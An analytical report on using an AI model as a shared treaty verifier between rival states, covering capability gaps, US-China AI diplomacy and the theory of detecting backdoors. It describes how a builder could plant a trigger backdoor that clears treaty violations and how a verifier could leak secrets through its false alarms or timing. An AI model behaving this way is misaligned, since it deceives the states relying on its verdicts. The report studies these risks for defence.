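# Unequal AI capability between rival states and trust in a shared treaty verifier

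## What a shared AI verifier is and why both sides must trust it

A shared AI verifier is an AI model that two rival states both rely on to judge whether they are keeping a treaty. No treaty uses one yet. Suppose two states agree to limit how much computing power either may spend on training any one AI model. One of them runs a large data centre, whose logs record which programs ran on which chips and for how long. An inspector who read the logs could tell whether the state had kept to the limit, but would also learn how its engineers design their best models, who rents the machines and perhaps what its armed forces are working on, so the state won't hand the logs over. The two governments instead install an AI model inside the data centre. The model reads all the logs, but the only information that leaves the building is its answer, "compliant" or "not compliant".

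The host is the state whose logs the model reads, and the inspector is the state that receives the answer. In a treaty that binds both, each would be the host for its own logs and the inspector for the other's. A human expert could also read the logs but would remember them afterward, whereas the operators can wipe a model's working memory after every run. They can also erase the data ordinary software holds, but such software is bad at interpreting evidence, such as judging whether ten medium-sized jobs were really one large job split into pieces.

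### Terms from nuclear arms control

Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem decades ago. An inspector can confirm that a container holds a real warhead by measuring the radiation coming out of it, but a detailed measurement reveals the warhead's design. The usual remedy is an information barrier. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007), from the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, defines this as the technology and procedures that keep the host's classified information from the inspector during a joint inspection, while still helping the inspector accurately assess what the host has declared. Typically, a sealed box takes the measurement, compares it with an agreed standard and lights a green or red lamp. The model in the data centre is also an information barrier, but it examines logs instead of radiation.

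Both sides have to trust the verifier, but for different reasons. Authentication is how the inspector gains confidence that the equipment reports the truth, and certification is how the host gains confidence that the equipment leaks no secrets. These definitions are close to those in *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols*, which Marleau (2015) presented to a meeting of American and Chinese arms control specialists in Beijing. Tolk defines authentication more narrowly, to mean that the equipment works as specified and nobody has tampered with it. The two definitions of authentication are nearly equivalent for a radiation detector, but an AI model can be exactly the one both states agreed to install and still give a false answer, so this report uses Marleau's wider definition.

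The two processes conflict. Authentication works best when the inspector can take the equipment away and dismantle it. Tolk's list of methods includes buying parts anonymously, so that an adversary can't alter them beforehand, and choosing devices at random for examination in a trusted laboratory, which often destroys them. But once a device has measured a real secret item, it may hold the secret and can no longer be chosen for examination, so the inspector loses access just as the equipment comes into real use. Computers make the conflict worse because, as Marleau observed, the host will want to own and thoroughly vet any computer that touches its secrets, which leaves the inspector unsure what the computer is actually running.

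One solution is to use no computer. Marleau described a scheme, due to Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in which neutrons pass through the warhead and strike a bank of detectors that register them as bubbles. The host preloads each detector with the complement of the count that a genuine warhead would produce. If the item is genuine, the preload and the measurement add up to the same total everywhere, so the resulting picture is flat and contains no information about the design, which satisfies the host. But the host also chose the preload and owns the detectors, so a flat picture gives the inspector little reason for confidence. To address this, the host brings several items and several preloaded detectors, and the inspector decides how to pair them. If the host had prepared one detector to suit a fake, the inspector would sooner or later pair it with a genuine warhead, and the picture would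 not be flat. The pairing only establishes that the items match one another, so the inspector still needs at least one that is known to be real.

Bubble detectors cannot read server logs, so a treaty like the one in the data centre example has to deal with the digital problem directly.

### Backdoors and the harm they could do

Tolk recommended thorough testing of any verification equipment but warned that testing will not find what he called a hidden switch, which lets an adversary make the equipment work correctly in tests and give altered results in actual use. The counterpart in an AI model is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour deliberately built into the model that appears only on inputs its maker has chosen. The condition that determines those inputs, called the trigger rule, might be a particular word or a combination of ordinary features that would almost never occur together by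 accident. On all other inputs, the model performs as well as one without a backdoor. The host writes the evidence that the verifier reads, so it can put the trigger there, whereas a hidden switch in a detector needs something to activate it, perhaps a radio signal.

If the host's engineers trained the model in the data centre, they could teach it to answer "compliant" whenever the last digits of the first six job numbers in a log form a particular sequence. The host's staff could then hide a treaty violation by renumbering six jobs. If those digits are otherwise random, about one log in a million will contain the sequence. An inspector who tested the model on 10,000 sample logs, all showing a forbidden training run, would have roughly a one in a hundred chance of meeting the sequence even once. If it did appear, the inspector would probably attribute the single wrong answer to ordinary error.

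If the inspector's engineers trained the model, it could leak the host's secrets to the inspector through its verdicts. A single verdict carries at most one bit of information, but many verdicts together can carry much more. Suppose the model gives a separate verdict on each of 1,024 log files every month, and its makers have trained it to raise one false alarm a month. The choice of which file to flag conveys ten bits, because 1,024 is two to the tenth power. After a year the inspector has 120 bits about whatever the makers trained the model to look for, enough to give the size of twelve secret projects to about one part in a thousand. To the host, the twelve false alarms look like the mistakes of an imperfect model.

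A verifier could leak information through its timing as well as its verdicts. Tolk gives the example of counting time in radiation equipment, where a detector that finishes quickly has probably measured a strong source. An AI model that took longer over some files than others could leak information in the same way, unless the host held every answer until a fixed time.

Both sides can examine a radiation detector's electronics. Tolk asked for systems that are simple, modular and fully documented, with all the source code open to inspection. An inspector can then read the software line by line and compare the hardware, by X-ray or under a microscope, with a "golden copy" from a trusted supplier. Most of this doesn't work for a neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI models. Its source code reveals little about its behaviour, which comes from the weights, often billions of numbers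 that a training process has adjusted in small steps until the answers improved. No engineer chose these numbers one by one, and no manual explains what each one does. A cryptographic check, one of Tolk's methods, can still show that the weights in the data centre exactly match the weights that both states approved. But if the network's maker planted a backdoor during training, the approved copy contains it too, so the comparison won't reveal it.

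### The American proposal for the Biological Weapons Convention

The closest thing to a government proposal for a shared AI verifier concerns biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development of disease as a weapon, and almost every country belongs to it, but it has no inspectors and no agreed way of checking compliance. Negotiators worked for years on a verification protocol, which the United States rejected in 2001. On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject, according to The Trench's commentary *A very thin gruel, indeed*. Neither the White House nor the State Department released a plan.

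Moscow was quick to approve. Responsible Statecraft reported the endorsement of the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, who called the idea "brilliant".

Specialists were less enthusiastic. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, found both scepticism and enthusiasm among them about AI's usefulness, but nobody who saw how AI could fill the verification gap alone. The obstacle he described is that the equipment used to make a medicine can also make a weapon, so an observer in the laboratory can't immediately tell which is being made. Better analysis helps only so much if the evidence looks the same in both cases. Fluegel, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, valued the speech mainly as a political signal from a government that had long resisted verification. He suggested keeping the administration interested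 by finding uses for exported American AI tools, for instance in countries' voluntary reports. That might well work, but it would also make the United States the supplier of the tools, giving a rival reason to worry about backdoors.

The most detailed sketch of a working system is Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*. Its AI system would read members' annual reports, along with scientific papers, patents, budgets and procurement notices, and flag oddities such as a jump in purchases of equipment for handling dangerous pathogens or an active laboratory that suddenly stops publishing. Human analysts would review the flags, and governments would then decide whether to ask questions through the convention's existing consultations. The article proposes a voluntary one-year pilot of this approach. It also points to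 a bias in the data. Of the 113 members that submitted reports, 74 kept theirs restricted, so a system limited to public reports would miss most of them and put the most scrutiny on the states that chose openness.

This is much less than a shared verifier. The model would work mainly from open sources, so it would need no information barrier. The article insists that AI should support human judgement and never decide compliance, because states are unlikely to accept "black box" judgements. It recommends that each concern come with explicit reasoning and time for a written reply. That is sensible for public data but fits badly with secret evidence, because the reasons for a verdict may reveal the secret, and an information barrier that outputs one word is a black box by design. On sabotage, the article considers outsiders who feed the system false documents or trick it into misbehaving, but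 not the possibility that the builder has hidden something in the model. It does expect some governments to resist a system that appears to be controlled by one country, such as the United States, or one company.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit in Washington, supported using new technology for compliance. It also recommended more conventional measures, including a stronger secretariat for the convention and a regular review of scientific advances.

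The United States followed up mainly at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025, during the convention's annual meeting. *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), the event's flyer, listed "What exactly is AI?" as the first question for discussion. According to The Trench, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno listed ways AI might help, such as improving members' reports, flagging worrying research and screening orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it with AI. A representative of a non-governmental organisation asked how anyone could ensure that AI works for verification, and how to keep confidence in it from eroding. The speakers sidestepped the questions. The United States submitted no working paper on the system. The Trench concluded that the president had no concrete concept in mind, and little has emerged since then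 to contradict that.

The formal negotiations have gone on without the American AI system. Since the convention's 2022 review conference, a working group has been drafting recommendations, including on verification, which it can adopt only by consensus. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) recorded that the group's December 2025 session ended without a final report. By February 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), delegations clearly agreed that the next review conference, in 2027, should set up a further group on compliance and verification, but they disagreed about what it should discuss. The United States wanted to confine verification to the convention's first two articles, and many others wanted a wider scope. In August, American delegates raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding". Delegates settled most of the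 remaining wording on verification that week, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reported that 93.5 per cent of the whole draft was agreed or provisionally agreed. The daily reports from the two sessions do not mention the American AI system.

NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) noted in September that this left five negotiating days, with transfer controls still in serious dispute. The last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres, in a video address that day, urged delegates to reach consensus on the report within the week. A path towards stronger verification was still under discussion. Even full agreement would send the 2027 conference a proposal for more talks on how to verify the convention. The choice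 of any AI model, and of who would build it, would come later.

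## What a capability gap consists of

Two states that rely on a shared verifier are unlikely to be equally good at examining it, whoever builds it. The capability gap is the difference between two states in their ability to hide behaviour in a model and to find behaviour that others have hidden. One way to measure this gap is to compare detection rates. A detection rate is the probability that a given auditor (a party that examines the verifier before or during use) finds a backdoor that is present. Suppose states A and B have equal time with a model and the same white-box access, which lets them study its weights and internal activity as well as its answers. If A's auditors would find 60 per cent of the backdoors planted by B's engineers, and B's auditors would find 20 per cent of those planted by A's, then A is ahead by 40 percentage points.

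To judge how worried to be, B needs to know its own detection rate against A, not just the difference between the two states' rates. The gap would be just as wide with rates of 95 and 55 per cent, but B would then catch more than half of what A planted. The gap is also only one of the things that can make B's rate low. If both rates were 5 per cent, there would be no gap, but neither state would have much reason to trust a model that the other had built.

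### The parts of the gap

B's detection rate depends on how well A hides and how well B searches. A state can be good at one and bad at the other, because a builder needs only one hiding place that works, while an auditor has to think of everything a builder might have done. An intelligence service that has spent years planting faults in other countries' equipment might therefore hide well and search badly. The remedy for a low rate depends on which skill is responsible. A could lend better tools to B's auditors if they are behind the state of the art, but even A's own tools won't help if A has a way of hiding that nobody can detect.

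Searching also takes computing power. The six-digit sequence that set off the backdoor in the earlier example would turn up in about one random log in a million. B would have to run about three million test logs to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. At one second per log, that takes five weeks on one machine or 50 minutes on a thousand, so a state with plenty of computers has an advantage. But the builder could make the sequence twelve digits long with almost no extra work, and the thousand machines would then need about 95 years. Auditors have better methods than random testing, and those also use computers, but more computing power does little to make up for not knowing where to look.

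The United States deliberately limits China's computing power. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, the most advanced American AI chip that China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, from the second tier of the company's range. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened the rules further, including for chips in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing time. For auditing, computing power may be the easiest part of the gap to close, because a treaty could give both states time on the same machines.

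Cryptography matters because a treaty would use it to protect the verifier after the audit. The inspector would compare a short cryptographic fingerprint of the weights in the data centre with the fingerprint of the weights that both states approved. A host that could forge a match could let the auditors approve an honest model and then install a different one. A state that could forge digital signatures might also alter verdicts as they leave the building.

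Recent events suggest that AI could create a difference of this kind. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American AI companies, announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. Both companies promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

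The companies said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses also do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards agency, which rest on different mathematics. If a treaty required those standards, these particular weaknesses would not matter to the verifier. The announcement does not show that the US government has exploited the flaws, or that the fingerprint check described above is among the broken methods. Beijing may have found the same flaws independently, and the companies noted that American labs are not the only ones doing research. Still, Washington knew of flaws in widely used cryptography before the public did. A Chinese official choosing a fingerprint method for a treaty could not learn from the announcement which older methods to avoid, and the advice on offer was to adopt the newer American standards.

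In July the same company had been much more open. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and another on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. If companies keep publishing harmless findings and withholding dangerous ones, the public record will understate the strength of whoever is ahead.

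Access to unreleased models is also part of the gap. Two states could have equally skilled auditors, but one might get the best tools months earlier. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the US-China talks on AI, describes a June 2026 US executive order that encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of pre-release access to their most capable models for classified testing. Access can also remain unequal after release. The analysis mentions a Commerce Department order barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5, an Anthropic model.

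A government does not automatically have access to the capabilities of its country's companies, though. The American scheme for early access is voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the government's largest pool of expertise in testing advanced models, but it has no power over their release. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. In Asia Society's view, China still has no body clearly empowered to evaluate the risks of advanced models. The gap between the two governments' ability to audit could therefore be narrower or wider than the gap between their best companies.

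### The builder's private knowledge

A builder has an advantage over an equally skilled auditor because the builder knows what it did. The engineers who chose the six-digit sequence can set off the backdoor on the first attempt. An equally good team from the other state doesn't know the sequence, or that the job numbers matter, or even whether there is a backdoor.

Even when two rival states are equally capable, the one that did not build the verifier has reason to distrust it. Suppose states A and B have the same engineers, computers, codebreakers and AI models. Each would find 30 per cent of the backdoors that the other might plant, so the capability gap is zero. A builds the verifier, and B thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that A has planted a backdoor. In 100 such cases, 50 models would contain a backdoor, of which B's auditors would catch 15 and miss 35. The other 50 models would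 be clean. So 35 of the 85 models that pass the audit would contain a backdoor, and if B's auditors find nothing, B should still put the chance of one at about 41 per cent. If B had built the model, A would have the same doubt.

If A gets better at hiding backdoors and B's detection rate falls from 30 to 10 per cent, the auditors miss 45 of the 50 backdoors. The chance that a model which passes contains one rises by only six percentage points, to 47 per cent, because it was already high. If equal states could find 90 per cent of each other's backdoors, that chance would be only 9 per cent after a clean audit, and a fall to 10 per cent detection would raise it by 38 points. How much a capability gap matters therefore depends on how good auditing would be between equals, which depends on what any auditor can achieve in principle. The 50 per cent starting point is a simplification, since a builder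 that expects to be caught has less reason to cheat.

A could tell B what it knows, but B could not easily check every claim. A can prove that it planted a backdoor by entering the trigger and letting B watch the verdict change, but it has no comparable way to prove that it planted nothing. If it handed over its training records, B would have to wonder whether they were complete. A post on a cryptography blog, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), points out that anyone can check a complete attack on a cipher by running the code and seeing that it recovers the keys, while a subtle speed-up is harder to check. Even with a machine-checkable proof, human experts often have to confirm that the theorem was formulated correctly. Similarly, B could confirm a crude backdoor in minutes, but might need years of verdicts to establish that one extra false alarm a month was leaking information.

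Private knowledge and capability call for different remedies. Training B's auditors narrows the capability gap, but A still knows things about the model that B does not. If both states built the model together at every step, A would have fewer secrets about it, though its engineers might still hide something from B's. When B, the weaker state, builds the verifier, each state has one of the advantages, because B knows what it planted and A is better at looking for it.

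### Four combinations of roles

The weaker state needs to know that the verifier's verdicts are true if it is the inspector (authentication), and that they leak no secrets if it is the host (certification). We call the stronger state A and assume for now that only one state's data centre is inspected and that one state builds the model while the other audits it.

| Stronger state (A) | Weaker state (B) | What fails for B | How |
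|---|---|---|---|
| Host and builder | Inspector and auditor | Authentication | A plants a backdoor that clears its own violations |
| Host and auditor | Inspector and builder | Authentication, usually less badly | A finds accidental faults in B's model and exploits them |
| Inspector and builder | Host and auditor | Certification | A trains the model to leak B's secrets through its verdicts |
| Inspector and auditor | Host and builder | Certification, usually less badly | A recovers secrets that B's model reveals by accident |

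B is worst off when A builds the verifier, because B must then find something that a better-equipped rival has hidden, whether a trigger in A's logs or a pattern in the false alarms.

If B builds the model itself, it can rule out a backdoor planted by A during training, but not its own mistakes. Neural networks make odd errors on certain inputs, and someone with the weights can search for those inputs systematically. A, as host, could rewrite the log of a forbidden training run in millions of ways on its own computers until the model classified one version as "compliant". B's engineers might never have noticed the fault. B could refuse to share the weights, but A has a legitimate need to examine any model that will read its secrets.

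As host and builder, B risks revealing its own data through the verifier's weights. B would naturally train the verifier on logs from its own data centres, since those are the ones it has. Models memorise some of their training data, so a skilled auditor from A, examining the weights to make sure that B hasn't rigged the verdict, might recover parts of the logs. B could train on invented logs instead and accept some loss of accuracy. Accidental weaknesses like this one are usually less useful to A than a backdoor of its own design, but they might be almost as useful if the capability gap were wide enough.

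If the treaty binds both states and A builds a single model for use in both countries, B has to worry that the verdicts on A's logs may be wrong and that secrets in its own logs may leak. If B builds the model instead, A still faces some risk, because even a strong auditor misses some backdoors.

### Why neither state knows the size of the gap

On its own, each state can test its auditors only against its own engineers. A can have one team plant backdoors and another look for them, which measures A's detection rate against itself. But the gap depends on A's rate against B and B's rate against A, and both states would have to take part in measuring either one. To measure B's rate, A would have to plant its best backdoor in a model and give the model to B's auditors. If they found it, A would lose a method it might want later, so A would be tempted to submit its second-best work. B would likewise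 be tempted to search with its second-best tools. The result would be a poor guide to a real contest. Auditors also learn little about their detection rates from ordinary work, since they usually never find out about the backdoors they miss.

Both governments also keep relevant information secret, or don't have it. Asia Society reports that the test for whether a model falls under the American executive order is classified, because its thresholds could reveal what the United States can do in cyber operations. Officials reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to pause publication of its model evaluations while the government implemented the order. China has no clearly empowered evaluator, so its leadership may not have a reliable estimate of its own position, let alone of the American one.

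That leaves the public mostly with benchmark scores, the results of standard tests in subjects such as mathematics, programming and science. Outside testers can use them to rank American and Chinese models and to estimate how many months separate the best of each. These rankings largely leave out models the companies have not released. The scores are also a poor measure of auditing skill, because testers already know the answers to benchmark problems, while an auditor has to search for a rare, concealed behaviour that may not exist. The scores don't measure skill at hiding either, because a good backdoor leaves them unchanged.

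A model that is better at mathematics and programming is probably a better assistant to an auditor, and the December findings came from tests of new models before release. A large lead on benchmarks is therefore some reason to suspect a lead in auditing. But no established method converts a lead of several months into a difference in detection rates, and the lead in auditing could differ from the lead on benchmarks if one state had put more people to work on backdoors.

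### How the two governments speak of the American lead

American officials treat the lead as an asset in negotiation. During President Trump's visit to Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led much of the AI diplomacy with China, told CNBC (2026) on 14 May that the United States could hold full discussions with China on AI "because we are in the lead". He said he did not think the same discussions would be happening if China were as far ahead. He called the Chinese "substantially behind us" but gave no figures, so the interview is better evidence of American motives than of the size of the gap.

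The Chinese foreign ministry announced after the visit that the two presidents had agreed to set up a dialogue on AI. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, collected reactions from Chinese scholars, who do not speak for the government. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favoured exchanges on incident reporting and model evaluation methods, provided they were mutual. She wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into compliance frameworks that the United States alone had defined. A verifier that the United States built and offered to China for inspection would be hard to distinguish from such a framework.

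In September, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each government notify the other of serious AI incidents. He presented the idea as a communication channel and nothing like a treaty, though he spoke of moving "from opaque to more transparency" (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The American side kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks. At the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that week, both governments confirmed that they would create the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify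 or what each side would have to tell the other.

These questions were still open in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. Each state also chooses what to report through the channel, and the other has no agreed way to verify it.

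One item on the American agenda, an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, could directly affect the gap. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries to hold such an exchange. It might improve the weaker side's auditing, depending on how much the stronger side was willing to share. The incentive to share is weak. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which carried a Reuters report of the speech, Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

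Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described fresh friction over American chip restrictions. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. He added that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026). Trump also used the visit to oppose global rules on AI, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026).

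Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither government has explained how the military understanding will work. The understanding would be very difficult to verify because the evidence that a human approved an operation would sit in military command systems, which are among the last things either state would let the other read. A shared verifier could in theory examine that evidence and report only whether a human had been involved, but each state would then have to give its military secrets to a model that the other might have tampered with.

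## What an auditor can rule out in principle

There are mathematical limits on what any auditor can detect, even one as capable as the model's developer. Cryptographic work since *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that, under standard assumptions, there are backdoors that no auditor with limited computing power can detect, even with white-box access. An audit that finds no backdoor therefore can't, in general, guarantee that the model has none. Theorists have since found some narrower guarantees that an auditor could still give.

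### Backdoors planted through labels

The most encouraging result for auditors is Kaneko's proof (October 2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, that poisoning, a common way of planting backdoors, can't produce one that is as one-sided as a digital signature. The holder of a signing key can sign any number of messages, and nobody else can work out how, however many signatures they see. If a backdoor worked this way, its builder could keep making new triggers, and an auditor who had seen thousands of them still couldn't recognise the next.

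In the proof, a trigger rule is a function V that equals 1 on every input that should set off the backdoor and 0 on every other input. The backdoored model gives a special response when V is 1 and behaves normally when V is 0. Kaneko counts the backdoor as installed only if the model misses at most a fraction ε₁ of triggers and gives the special response to at most a fraction ε₀ of other inputs. Without the second limit, a model that gave the special response to every input would count as a perfect backdoor, though it would contain no rule.

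The auditor has white-box access, sees everything the model needs to run, and knows the whole training procedure except the rule. The model must be self-contained, so it can't query an outside server to check whether an input is a trigger.

The theorem concerns backdoors that a builder installs by poisoning, meaning that the rule V enters training only through the labels. The builder draws example inputs from some distribution, labels each one according to V, and trains the model on the labelled examples. Everything else, including the architecture, the starting weights and the random numbers used in training, must be independent of V. In the data centre example, the host's engineers would collect thousands of logs that all show a forbidden training run. They would label each log "compliant" if it contained the special sequence of job numbers and "not compliant" if it didn't, then train the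 model on all of them.

Kaneko formally defines a backdoor as one-sided if it meets two conditions. First, the builder can install it in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Second, any auditor who also works in polynomial time, with a polynomial number of labelled examples, has only a negligible chance of reconstructing V to within a fixed error rate below one half. An auditor can therefore defeat the one-sidedness with even a rough reconstruction of V.

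Kaneko's central lemma is that installing a rule by poisoning is itself a way of learning the rule. The proof takes four steps:

1. The builder feeds *m* labelled examples into the training procedure and gets a model.
2. Anyone can use that model to test for triggers, by showing it a new input and seeing whether it gives the special response.
3. If the backdoor works, the test is right about nearly all new inputs. Its error rate is at most ε₁ × (share of triggers) + ε₀ × (share of other inputs).
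4. Nothing about the rule went into the procedure except the labelled examples. Labelled examples went in and an accurate predictor of labels came out, which is the definition of a learning algorithm.

If half the inputs are triggers, and the backdoor misses 4 per cent of them and fires on 2 per cent of the other inputs, then using it as a test for triggers gives the wrong answer 3 per cent of the time. An auditor with *m* labelled examples can run the builder's procedure on them and expect an equally good test.

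Under the corollary, the builder can install the rule by poisoning only if an efficient algorithm can learn it, because a successful installation would itself be such an algorithm. In that case, the auditor can reconstruct the rule with no more examples than the builder used. A secret key doesn't help the builder, because the auditor can read a key that arrives with the input, and a key in the weights could only have got there through the labels.

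### Kaneko's experiments

Kaneko tried this on four open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the learnable rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, each position had a secret random multiplier. Each number was multiplied by the multiplier for its position, and the list was a trigger if the sum of the results left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. For long enough lists, recovering such multipliers from examples is a standard hard problem in cryptography.

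The builder trained each model on up to 10,000 triggers, along with non-triggers and ordinary text. The auditor received the same number of labelled examples and trained the same base model to classify inputs as triggers or non-triggers. The table gives each side's percentage accuracy on new inputs at 10,000 triggers. Guessing would score 50.

| Model | Learnable rule, builder | Learnable rule, auditor | Hard rule, builder | Hard rule, auditor |
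|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91 | 91 | 51 | 48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 89 | 86 | 50 | 51 |
| Mistral-7B | 86 | 85 | 50 | 51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94 | 93 | 51 | 50 |

On the learnable rule, both sides performed close to chance with ten triggers and improved together as the number of triggers grew. On the hard rule, neither improved. The builder's models scored 82 to 87 per cent on the hard-rule examples they had trained on, so they had memorised many of the answers without finding the rule.

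Kaneko also ran three published attacks, triggered respectively by a type of sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The builder's accuracy was 86, 79 and 90 per cent, and the auditor's was 84, 80 and 88. Their inventors designed the attacks to evade particular detectors, but this did not protect them against an auditor with examples.

The evidence for the hard rule is weaker than it looks. Lists of 16 numbers are too short for real cryptographic hardness, as Kaneko acknowledges. The rule was also hard only for the kind of training that both sides used, so an auditor with a better algorithm might have learned it. Both sides had the same base model and training budget, so they were equally matched. A weaker state might not have the compute to rerun a stronger state's training procedure, even if that procedure runs in polynomial time.

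### The examples an auditor must already hold

For a treaty, the theorem's most important assumption is that the auditor starts with labelled, representative examples of the trigger. Kaneko says that white-box access does not supply these examples and that a builder can make them hard to get. An auditor who has them already knows that the model has a backdoor. The theorem would help that auditor recognise further triggers, but it doesn't help an auditor find out whether a backdoor exists.

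Suppose state B's auditors had 50 logs that set off the job-number backdoor. They would soon notice that the last digits of the first six job numbers were the same in every log. Without such logs, they would have to find the trigger by testing, which could take decades even on a thousand machines if the sequence had twelve digits.

Companies get examples from red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and from investigating incidents. An inspector would find incidents hard to investigate. If B learned from a spy that the verifier had cleared a violation, B still wouldn't have an example, because the log containing the trigger would be behind the information barrier in A's data centre.

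If B suspects that A's model is leaking secrets through false alarms, it can use its own logs as host to collect the files that the model flagged. But it can't tell which flags were signals and which were ordinary errors, so it may label some of them wrongly. In Kaneko's general bound, if a share η of the labels is wrong, the auditor needs 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many examples, which is about 1.6 times as many when 10 per cent are wrong and 25 times as many when 40 per cent are. The leaking model described earlier raised only twelve false alarms a year, so B would have few examples to learn from.

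An auditor can also try to extract triggers from the model itself, which researchers call trigger inversion. Kaneko tested this with an existing method, Piccolo, on rules that required an input to contain all *k* secret strings. Piccolo searched for strings that made the special response more likely. The auditor then gave the model inputs built from those strings and labelled each by whether it produced the response.

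With one or two secret strings, this method worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, the auditor needed roughly three times as many examples. With nine, some runs failed to reach 95 per cent accuracy within 10,000 examples, and with ten, most failed. So a fairly simple rule was enough to defeat this method when the auditor was limited to 10,000 examples.

Piccolo also searched for a known response, an advantage that a treaty auditor would lack. Kaneko's backdoored models produced a fixed hostile phrase that a model without a backdoor would hardly ever write. A backdoored treaty verifier would falsely report "compliant", which is also the correct verdict on most logs. An auditor would have to start from logs known to show violations and look for changes that flip the verdict, and this search would find the model's accidental faults as well as anything its builder had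 planted.

### Routes that the theorem leaves open

A trigger rule can enter a model through labels, but also through training examples that the builder has optimised against the rule, the random numbers used in training, direct changes to the weights, or an outside service that the model consults. Kaneko's theorem covers labels and keys that arrive with the input, but does not cover the rest. Every known cryptographic backdoor uses one of these other routes.

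A state that builds the verifier controls nearly every route for tampering with it. The state picks the training examples, generates the random numbers and holds the weights before anyone else sees them. A sealed data centre could at most rule out tampering through the outside service. The theorem therefore protects well against someone who can tamper only with the data, such as a contractor hired to label logs, but poorly against the government that runs the training, which can avoid the one route where an auditor has a guarantee.

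### Catching a trigger in use

Perhaps the auditor doesn't need to find the backdoor in advance. It might be enough to recognise a trigger when the host submits one, and to reject the verdict. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analysed this as a game:

1. The builder chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function *f* from some class of functions.
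2. Chance picks one input from the distribution to be the trigger.
3. The builder produces a backdoored function *f\** from the same class. It must give a different answer from *f* on the trigger but agree with *f* on all but a fraction ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the auditor receives *f* with a random input or *f\** with the trigger. The auditor has to say which.

The class is defendable if the auditor can win nearly every time. The choice of trigger must be random, because a builder that could choose its own could make the honest and backdoored functions mirror images of each other, and the auditor would have no way to tell which was which.

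How often an auditor with unlimited computing power can win depends on the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination of yes and no. If the dimension is *d* and the backdoor changes a fraction ε of the answers, the auditor's best chance of winning is 1 minus some constant times *d* × ε, or one half if that is larger. The auditor can therefore win reliably only if the backdoor changes far fewer than one answer in *d*.

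The auditor's winning strategy is to ignore the function's answer on the suspicious input and predict the honest answer from the function's other answers. The auditor learns a new function from a small random sample of those answers, repeats this with many samples, and takes a majority vote of the new functions on the suspicious input. If the samples are small enough, most of them contain none of the answers that the builder changed, so the vote usually gives the honest answer. This method works best against rare triggers, which are the hardest to find by random testing.

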